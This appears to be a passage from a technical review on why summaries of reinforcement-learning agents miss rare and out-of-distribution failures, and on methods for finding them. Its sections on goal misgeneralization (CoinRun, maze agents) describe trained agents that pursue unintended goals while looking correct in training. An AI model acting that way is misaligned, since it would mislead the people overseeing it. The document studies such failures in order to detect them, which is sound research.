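Participants who guessed or answered carelessly would be right about 33% of the time in the first task, so a score of 4% means that people had learned something false. They had probably seen the agent succeed and expected it to succeed everywhere. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed this. Critical states hardly corrected this assumption, because they all came from runs that started in the familiar room.

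Videos of runs from varied places led to significantly better answers than the other two kinds of video, but raised accuracy only to the level of guessing. Most people who watched them still could not recognise how the agent fails, even though they had seen it fail from the same places the questions were about.

In the second task, the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, and the differences were not significant. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time. All three groups scored below that, though above the 50% expected from guessing at random between two options.

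Frost and colleagues call their results mixed. Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) state more firmly, in *Explaining robot policies*, that showing an agent in places it does not normally visit is more effective when its environment changes. Several researchers worked on both papers.

This study can't settle how well people foresee failures, because it had only ten people per group in one task and about twenty in the other. Its participants were online workers with little time to study the agent. Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers, who could get to know the task and how agents typically behave. Developers might well do better, but a passenger deciding whether to trust a self-driving car is more like the online workers. The task was also unusually easy to summarize, since ten videos are enough to show an agent starting from each of the four rooms.

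## Why a finite summary can miss failures in new situations

In the study by Frost and colleagues, showing people more runs from the familiar starting room would not have helped, because a well-trained agent that always starts in one room takes nearly the same path to the goal every time. Other failures happen under the usual conditions, but so rarely that a short recording will probably not contain one. Longer recordings help people see these rare failures, but not failures that occur only in unfamiliar situations.

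### Failures too rare to record

If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, the probability that n recorded runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average, the probability that 50 recorded runs contain no failure is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Fifty is a realistic number, since Amir and Amir chose their Pac-Man clips from 50 games and SySLLM usually works from 50 episodes.

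The first three rows of the table give this probability for other cases. The last row gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence when a recording contains no failures.

| | 50 runs | 500 runs | 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fails 1 time in 100 | 60.5% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| Agent fails 1 time in 1,000 | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| Agent fails 1 time in 10,000 | 99.5% | 95.1% | 60.7% |
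| Highest plausible failure rate | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The last row comes from setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p, which gives roughly 3/n. Fifty clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%. A delivery robot that fails 5% of the time could still complete fifty clean runs, yet it would fail about five times a day if it made 100 daily deliveries.

A developer needs 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of recording at least one failure that happens, on average, once in 1,000 runs. A computer can often simulate that many, but nobody will watch them all, so the summary has to select the right ones. If three of 3,000 games end in disaster, five games picked at random will include at least one of the three only about 0.5% of the time. A good importance score could do much better if the agent's value estimates reflect the danger, but no score can select an event that is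 not in the recorded runs.

These figures are optimistic if the runs are not independent. In a game without randomness that always starts the same way, an agent that always takes the same action in the same state plays the same game 50 times, so the recording contains no more information than one run.

The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. If every recorded run starts in the same room, the agent could complete a million runs without failing and still fail every time it starts in a different room. Researchers call a situation *out-of-distribution* if it differs in kind from those the agent encountered in training.

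### Different agents with the same summary

For unfamiliar situations, a general argument shows that no method of selecting or describing recorded behaviour can be enough:

1. Take two agents that choose the same action in every state that comes up in the recordings.
2. If they start in the same states and meet the same chance events, they pass through the same states and collect the same rewards. Their recordings are identical.
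3. A method that uses only the recordings has the same input for both agents, so it produces the same summary. If it picks clips at random, any given set of clips is equally likely for both.
4. Someone who knows the agents only from this summary has no basis for expecting them to act differently in a new state.
5. If they do act differently there, a single prediction for both must be wrong for at least one of them.

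The argument applies to video clips, sentences and graphs drawn from recorded moves, even if the viewer remembers everything and reasons perfectly. A very large number of agents can share the same summary. If the recordings leave out ten junctions with two exits each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different policies fit them. For comparison, the small Pac-Man game described earlier has about 74 trillion states.

Most of these policies are absurd, and training would never produce them. If Pac-Man avoids ghosts in every corridor in the recordings, a viewer can reasonably expect him to avoid them in other corridors too. A summary of recorded behaviour still cannot guarantee anything about new situations, but how often it will mislead people depends on whether ordinary training produces agents that look right in familiar situations and go wrong in others.

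### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed that a trained agent can fail in new situations. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which differed in layout but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

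The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to move right, which had always led to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. The reward function was correct, so the problem was what the agent had learned from it.

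In a summary made from the training levels, every successful clip would show the agent jumping over obstacles and reaching the coin, so a viewer would conclude that it was seeking the coin. A language model that had read the task description would probably write the same. Even demonstrations chosen to teach the agent's objective would not correct this mistake, because on these levels a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end favour the same behaviour.

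Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin in 50,000 levels where it could be anywhere. The agent got it 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved right, with random jumps, and often found the coin in its path. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding hazards better, rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

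If the agent gets the coin in 59% of levels where the coin has been moved, five such levels chosen at random have a 93% chance of including at least one where it doesn't. Five clips from such levels could therefore be enough to raise suspicion, while 5,000 clips from the training levels would not be.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the 100,000 training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it in the test. Those 2,000 or so levels were evidently enough to affect what the agent learned, but a summary based on a few recorded levels could still miss a failure that occurs only among them. Suppose an agent ignored the coin despite this training and, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, missed it in 41% of the levels where it had been moved. It would then miss the coin for this reason in about 0.8% of all training levels, and 50 recorded levels would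 have a 66% chance of containing no such case.

### Other goals that come apart

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three maze tasks. The table's last column gives the conclusion a viewer would probably draw from training runs.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did | Likely conclusion from training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner | It looks for cheese |
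| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time | It looks for yellow lines |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with rewards for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests | It collects keys to open chests |

The second conclusion is true, but it doesn't establish whether the colour or the shape matters. A careful viewer might notice that the training runs don't show which one does. In CoinRun, the viewer would have to realise that the coin's position never varied, which is easy to overlook in five clips with different obstacles.

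An agent can also fail in a new situation without pursuing a wrong goal. It may get stuck or move about aimlessly, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, they proposed comparing how well the agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal and how well it fits a simple rule that responds only to the agent's surroundings. In a small grid world with paths they constructed, this method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a path to the wrong place and 6.7% for a mostly random one. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger tasks. The distinction still matters to a supervisor, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

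*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) links such failures to the rarity of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from an unintended one. A level distinguishes the two if an agent could pursue the unintended goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. Suppose total rewards range from 0 to 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If only one training level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals, an agent that pursues the wrong one everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average, which is small enough for training to stop. If 90% of the levels it meets later distinguish the goals, and it loses more than 0.8 in each by pursuing the wrong one, its average loss will be more than 0.72.

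Such an agent can pass training because the levels that matter are rare, and a summary is likely to miss its mistakes for the same reason, since 50 training runs have a 95% chance of including none of those levels. The proof shows only that training can accept such an agent, but in grid-world experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that standard training on random levels did produce goal misgeneralization. Training that kept choosing levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result was more robust, though not in every case.

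### Using the agent's value estimates

Two agents that behave identically in the recordings can differ in their Q-values, network internals or training. A method that uses any of these can therefore produce different summaries for them.

Short summaries cannot distinguish every pair of agents, whatever information they are based on. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts of 1,000 characters. If Pac-Man had only two moves in each of 74 trillion states, the number of possible policies would have about 22 trillion digits, so a great many policies would have to share the same summary. The extra information could still help a method distinguish the agents that people most need to tell apart.

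The CoinRun agent's network had two parts, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated the value of each state and guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

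This would have been a clear warning before anyone moved the coin in a game. But the comparison needs images of the end of a level without a coin, and in the training levels the coin and the end wall always appeared together. A high value at the end of a training level could therefore have been due to either. Reading the values helped because the researchers also looked at states outside the recorded ones.

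The critic did not reliably predict what the agent would do next. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone relying on it would have predicted that the agent would stay there. This kind of mismatch between estimates and actions cannot occur in an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value.

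### Reading the policy itself

Anyone with full access to a policy can compute its action in any state, including states the agent has never encountered. Knowing which states to try is harder, but a readable policy can suggest some.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose their moves through a decision tree, using named quantities such as the distance between two objects. In Pong, the tree showed that an agent positioned its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are more than 99% correlated. Recordings of ordinary games would therefore hardly distinguish an agent that follows the ball from one that follows the opponent.

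The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The same happened to agents with ordinary neural networks, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles and had not revealed a problem. Training the readable agent without information about the opponent solved the problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a Pong program in which one of six conditions uses the opponent's height. Its developers replaced that height with the ball's and did not need to retrain anything.

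*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents another case study of using a readable decision tree to detect a wrong goal, in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved during training.

The Pong result is stronger evidence than a map or a video because the tree led to a specific test, which confirmed what the tree showed. However, the tree described only the readable agent, and the finding that the neural networks failed in the same way was separate. Someone must also supply the quantities that the tree may use. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their list doesn't cover mazes, so the method would not yet suit Pac-Man.

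### Predicting new behaviour from training

An agent's training history can also hint at what it will do in new situations. Someone who knew that the coin never moved during training could have guessed that the CoinRun agent might not learn to look for it. Brown and Young (2026) turned such guesses into numerical predictions in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

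Brown and Young trained agents to move through small mazes and reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, others on one and then another. The main analysis covers 108 of these training sequences, which they call pipelines. Another 190 pipelines included mazes with a second object that earned no reward. Each pipeline produced one agent. Brown and Young then tested every agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any.

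The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, a single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent also followed colour, so a viewer cannot rely on a general rule about which feature an agent has learned.

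Goals from the first stage of training still had some effect after the second. The prediction method, called *latent policy gradients*, reproduces this by simulating how each feature gains value during training. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose every feature starts at 0, shapes gain value twice as fast as colours, and training continues until the goal object is worth 1.5.

- An agent that trains only on a red ring ends up with 0.5 for red and 1 for ring.
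- Another agent trains first on a red cross, which gives it 0.5 for red and 1 for cross. It then trains on a red ring. The ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so its value has to rise by only 1. Red therefore goes up to 0.83, the ring shape gets 0.67, and cross keeps its 1.

The method turns these values into probabilities. In a maze with objects worth v₁ and v₂, the agent reaches the first with probability e^v₁ / (e^v₁ + e^v₂ + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither. If blue has a value of 0, the predictions for a maze with a blue cross and a blue ring are as follows.

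| Training | Reaches blue cross | Reaches blue ring | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Red cross, then red ring | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Both agents have learned to go to red rings, so recordings from mazes with only a red ring would look much the same. But their training histories lead to opposite predictions for the new maze, which means training history can distinguish agents whose summaries are identical.

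The actual method describes each agent by ten numbers and has 57 settings shared by all agents. Most of these determine how quickly features gain value and how training on one feature affects the others. Brown and Young fitted the settings to three quarters of the pipelines at a time and predicted the choices of agents from the rest. The table shows the average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed probabilities, where 0 is a perfect prediction.

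| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for all three outcomes | 0.368 |
| The last training stage only | 0.207 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.155 |
| All stages in order | 0.153 |

Earlier goals clearly matter, but their order adds little on average. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's observed choices would still leave an error of 0.125, so the predictions are fairly close to the best possible from adding up feature values. When Brown and Young fitted the settings to all the data, the method identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. The figure was 79.0% when the test left out the chance of reaching neither object. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training had an error of 0.185 when predicting agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

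This method partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar situations, because it can predict choices that an agent has never had to make, without observing that agent. But to fit the settings, Brown and Young needed the choices of many similar agents in the same 276 test mazes, so someone still has to think of the new situations and run agents in them.

The method also works only with features that someone has listed. The listed features were colours and shapes, and the objects appeared in random places, so the agents had no reason to learn a preference for a location. Such a list would have missed the CoinRun agent's tendency to move right. Brown and Young tested one type of network and one training algorithm, with at most two stages of training, and warn that values may not simply add up in more complex settings.

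Finally, the experiment included only one trained agent per pipeline. Training involves chance, so two agents with the same training history can still turn out differently, but the method would make the same prediction for both. The experiment does not show how large such differences are.

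## Searching for situations in which the agent fails or surprises

Brown and Young's predictions still depend on someone thinking of the new situations. A program can take over part of this work by trying out many situations and keeping those in which the agent does badly or does something unexpected. Most methods follow the same loop:

1. The developer defines a failure or surprise in a form that a computer can check, such as a fall, a collision or a very low Q-value.
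2. The program generates candidate situations. It may draw them from the usual starting conditions, alter ones it has already tried or create new ones.
3. It scores each candidate, either by running the agent there or by using a cheaper estimate.
4. It keeps high-scoring candidates that differ from one another, so that ten versions of the same crash do not fill the list.
5. A person reviews the results, usually as pictures or clips.

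HIGHLIGHTS-DIV already does the last three steps, but only on states from ordinary play. Sequeira and Gervasio's interestingness elements could also serve as scores.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Rare failures are hard to search for because they provide so little data to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoid robots to stay standing. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. A 95% chance of seeing even one fall would require more random test runs than the whole training had taken, and one fall is not enough to learn which starting poses are dangerous.

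Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often than the finished one. For each training run, Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting pose, how far training had progressed, how much random noise was in the agent's actions, and whether it fell. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from any starting pose. To find a failure of the finished agent, their program draws 10,000 poses, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. This saves time because a prediction takes far less time than a run.

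The predictions have to rank the poses correctly by risk, but their absolute values can be wrong. If the predictor overestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the same pose still comes first. The method also requires that the finished agent fail in ways related to the failures of its earlier versions. If the last stage of training introduces a new kind of mistake, the predictor has no examples of it.

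Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning agents from the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This usually worked better than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent. An agent can learn to handle those particular conditions while still having the underlying weakness.

### Correcting the failure rate

A test that favours dangerous starts makes the agent look much less reliable than it is. *Importance weighting* corrects for this. If normal use produces a start x with probability p(x) and the test picks it with probability q(x), each failure from x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The estimated failure rate after n runs is

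P̂ = (1/n) Σ c_t × p(x_t)/q(x_t),

where c_t is 1 if run t ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose 1% of a delivery robot's trips start in a narrow passage, where it fails 10% of the time. The rest start on open floor, where it fails once in 10,000 trips. A test runs 10,000 trips from each starting place, and the robot fails at exactly these rates.

| Start | Trips tested | Failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
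|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 20 |
| Open floor | 10,000 | 1 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 | 1.98 |

The raw failure rate is 1,001 in 20,000, or 5%. The weighted rate is 21.98 in 20,000, or 0.11%, which is the robot's true failure rate in normal use. Random testing would also give 0.11% on average, but from only about 22 failures, so it would need about five times as many trips to be equally precise.

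The weighted estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average. The test picks start x with probability q(x), and the weight divides by q(x), so the two cancel and leave the share of failures that x causes in normal use. This works even if the predictor is poor, as long as the test has some chance of picking every start from which the agent can fail.

A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least if the test picks each start x with probability proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure from x. In the example, about 24% of the trips would then start in the passage. If nearly all of them did, the estimate would vary more, because too few trips would start on open floor, where each failure carries a large weight.

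They tested both uses of the predictor on the humanoid and on a car that had to drive around simulated tracks without hitting the wall. The first four rows of the table give the median of five agents.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find one failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
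| Time with the predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the search needed 198 times fewer runs for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The last two rows show how many runs it took to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three. The savings there, 14-fold and 34-fold, are smaller because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

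The predictor also helped choose between versions of an agent. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. Selecting by the weighted estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one expected from random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

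All these tests use starting states from the usual range, so the method is suited to finding rare failures under familiar conditions. It would not have found the CoinRun agent's indifference to the coin, because the coin was always in the same place in the usual levels.

### Generating states from the agent's outputs

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, create situations that nobody has recorded. They first train a network to compress 10,000 recorded game screens into 100 numbers each and to reconstruct the screens from those numbers. Such networks tend to lose small objects, such as the ball in Pong, because a few wrong pixels hardly affect the average error. The researchers therefore give more weight to pixels that a saliency map marks as important to the agent. They also train the network so that the agent responds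 to the reconstructions as it does to the originals.

To check the result, they let agents play while seeing only reconstructed screens. The Pong agent scored 14 points, the same as with the real screens, compared with −8 when an ordinary network of this kind made the reconstructions. In the game Q*bert, however, the average score fell from 64 to 31, so those reconstructions still lacked something the agent needed.

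The second stage starts from random numbers, which the network turns into a picture, and adjusts them step by step until the agent's response to the picture has a chosen property. The user can ask for a high Q-value for a particular action, or for a low Q-value even for the best action, which produces situations where every action has a low expected return. The user can also ask for a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which is the importance score of HIGHLIGHTS applied to generated states. A penalty keeps the numbers within the range that the network learned to turn into realistic pictures.

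In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues generated screens that made the agent value that action highly. Many showed very little oxygen, whichever action the researchers had targeted, although surfacing is the only sensible move when air is running out. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface in time, so they watched it play and found that it died mostly from suffocation. They acknowledge that the recorded screens could have revealed the same flaw, but looking at a handful of generated pictures was much easier.

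They also trained a car in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road only when it was safe. They then generated 16 situations in which the car expected little reward. These contained other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but the car was not about to hit a person in any of them. When they moved the car to a simulator where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran into these pedestrians.

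This second finding depended on noticing that something was missing, which participants in the Pong study of critical states often failed to do. Rupprecht and colleagues knew what to look for because they had made the pedestrians careful on purpose. They did not test whether anyone else would notice what was missing.

The generated pictures were usually new. In 73% of them, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from those of the closest recorded screen. However, the situations they show may not be possible in the game. A viewer can see what the agent would do next but not what would follow, because the game cannot be resumed from a picture.

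### Steering the agent into unfamiliar places

Frost and colleagues avoid impossible states by having the agent travel to new places using only legal moves. The program does the following:

1. It runs the agent as usual and stops it at a random point.
2. A second policy takes over for a fixed number of steps and heads for states that the agent rarely visits.
3. The agent takes back control, and the viewer watches what it does from there.

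Ideally, the second policy makes every reachable state equally likely. If the developer knows which situations the agent will face, the policy can aim for those instead. Frost and colleagues wrote a program that did this perfectly in their small grid world. In a larger task, the second policy would have to learn to explore, and it might miss some states.

In their user study, described earlier, people who watched such videos recognised the agent's behaviour in an unfamiliar room only about as often as they would have by guessing. Viewers may therefore fail to draw the right conclusion even if the search for new places is perfect.

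Frost and colleagues expect the method to help if the agent starts somewhere else in the same environment, or if the environment changes in a way the agent doesn't detect, such as a missing piece of wall in a distant corner. The method will probably not help if the agent's moves have different effects everywhere, or if the agent faces a situation that no sequence of moves can produce. CoinRun is an example of the last case, because the agent cannot move the coin.

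A much smaller deviation can expose single mistakes. Clifford F and colleagues change one of the agent's actions at a time to show that its own path was better. If the altered path turns out better, the agent chose poorly at that step. A developer could therefore use the same runs to search for bad decisions, including ones that the agent's Q-values do not reveal.

### Testing borrowed from software engineering

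Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, find dangerous situations by first solving the task without the agent. In the video game Super Mario Bros., their program tries one action after another, backing up whenever Mario dies, until it finds a way through the level. A *boundary state* is a point on this path where Mario can still survive but a wrong action can make his death certain.

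The program then replays the solution up to a boundary state and lets the trained agent take over for 40 steps. If Mario dies, the agent fails the test. The position cannot have been hopeless, since the solution continues from there.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents with different sets of moves. An agent that could only run right and jump failed about 10% of the tests, and the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. Tests that started slightly before or after a boundary state revealed some failures that the basic tests had missed. These percentages apply only to dangerous places that the program had picked out, some of which an agent playing by itself might never reach.

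Across agents, training stages and sets of tests, higher rewards usually went with fewer deaths (r = −0.7). Among the agents with little training, however, the safest one collected the lowest reward, so average reward alone would have been a poor indicator of safety.

Later work has concentrated on *fuzzing*, a technique that tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. Each method had five 12-hour runs on each of three tasks to make an agent fail. The table shows the average number of failures for a two-legged robot on rough ground and for a self-driving car in a realistic simulator. The last column gives the number of groups the researchers found when they sorted the car's failures by what the car did.

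| Method | How it chooses tests | Robot failures | Car failures | Groups of car failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | At random | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Alters earlier tests quickly, with little guidance | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | Looks for failures with different behaviour | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | Learns what normal tests look like and generates unusual ones | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
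| CureFuzz | Prefers situations that a second network finds unfamiliar | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs early if they resemble previous ones | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures, but its car failures fell into only two groups. SeqDivFuzz found about a quarter as many car failures, but they fell into four times as many groups. A person with time to watch ten clips would probably learn more from SeqDivFuzz's failures. The car results are uncertain because the number of failures some methods found varied by more than half from run to run.

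Random testing came second on the robot, ahead of four methods designed to outperform it. It spends no time choosing tests, so it can run many more of them. Kang and colleagues used a simplified version of MDPFuzz for a similar reason. They report that *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that simpler rules often did better than MDPFuzz's original method of measuring which situations it had already covered.

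The totals also exaggerate how many separate flaws an agent has. Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if either the starting situation or the path differs, so thousands of failures may come from one weakness. Different methods mostly found failures from different starting situations, which is a good reason to combine several methods.

Other methods train a failure predictor, as Uesato and colleagues did. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that two of these, STARLA and Indago, need a set of tests already marked as passed or failed. Developers can take such records from training, but someone with only the finished agent has to produce them first.

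### Letting people search for themselves

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets the viewer decide what to look for, whereas the designer of an automatic search decides this in advance. For example, the paper's Frogger agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason. A viewer who notices this can ask for clips in which the frog moves down although the road ahead is free, watch them, and then refine the question.

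Users fill in menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For a simulated highway, they might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The menus allow 30,000 queries for the highway and almost 11 billion for Frogger. In pilot studies, people had typed their questions freely, but requests such as "The Frog can jump longer" were too vague for a program to answer.

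The system searches a library of recorded play. Hand-written rules label each state with predicates such as "lane 1" or "behind a car". The system translates the user's choices into a formula about the order in which these predicates become true. It reads through a recording until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then reads backwards to find where the clip starts.

Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, people without expert knowledge could understand and write queries, although some misread relations such as "behind". In the second, people with some knowledge of AI had to find faults in an agent, and they did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed policy summary. They also came up with explanations for the agent's behaviour and tested them with further queries. These results are encouraging for developers, who have a reason to spend time on such questions, but a passenger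 in a self-driving car might never ask any.

ASQ-IT can only return situations that are in its library. If a query returns nothing, either the agent avoids that behaviour or the situation never came up. An empty result can still be useful. If a user searched recordings from CoinRun's training levels for a coin away from the right-hand wall, they would get no clips, and might realise that they didn't know how the agent would respond to a coin there. But the query would need a predicate for the coin's position, which a designer would have had to think of beforehand.

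### Impossible situations

A search that can change anything may produce situations that no agent could handle. For example, a car that starts a metre from a wall at full speed will crash whatever it does. Kang and colleagues therefore count a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeds in the same situation. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from recordings of a separately trained agent and left out recordings that ended in a fall.

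Kang and colleagues' check is strict, so it also discards some real failures. Their second driving agent failed in 2.5% of random situations, and some of those may have had a solution that neither agent found. The check misses flaws that both agents share, as do summaries that compare two agents.

A situation that passes the check can also be unrealistic. A very good driver might avoid a dozen people who all run into the road at once, but hitting one of them would not show that a car is unsafe in normal traffic.

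### Failures that the score does not recognise

If a search of CoinRun levels counted only deaths as failures, an agent that ran past the coin and reached the end wall safely would pass every test, even on levels with the coin in a new place. The developer has to count missing the coin as a failure too, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

Like importance scores, a search for states with low Q-values misses any danger the agent has not learned to recognise. The self-driving car's missing pedestrians are an example from practice. Running the agent and recording the outcome avoids this problem, but takes longer and needs a simulator.

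Surprise is harder to score than failure because it depends on what the reviewer expects. One option is to ask reviewers what the agent will do in each candidate situation and keep those they predict incorrectly.

### Making failures look more common than they are

A good search can find ten crashes whether a car crashes on one trip in ten or one in 10,000. A viewer who sees only the crashes could reasonably reject the car in either case. Developers can use importance weighting to estimate the failure rate and show it with the clips.

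The clips can also misrepresent which failures matter most. In the delivery robot example, 1,000 of the 1,001 recorded failures happened in the narrow passage, so ten clips picked at random would almost certainly all show it. In normal use, however, 9% of failures would happen on open floor. The single recorded open-floor failure has a weight of 1.98, so it stands for as many real failures as 99 of those in the passage. The reviewer could see this if each kind of failure were labelled with its share of the weighted total.

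Ordinary runs could also provide context, as frequent states did in Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study. That study did not use failures found by a search, so whether showing ordinary runs alongside such failures would help needs testing.

Setting the weights requires knowing how often each situation occurs in normal use. A developer can count past trips to get this for the robot's starting points, but has no such record for a change that has not happened yet, such as a coin in a new place. The clip can show what the agent does after such a change, but the reviewer has to judge separately how likely the change is.
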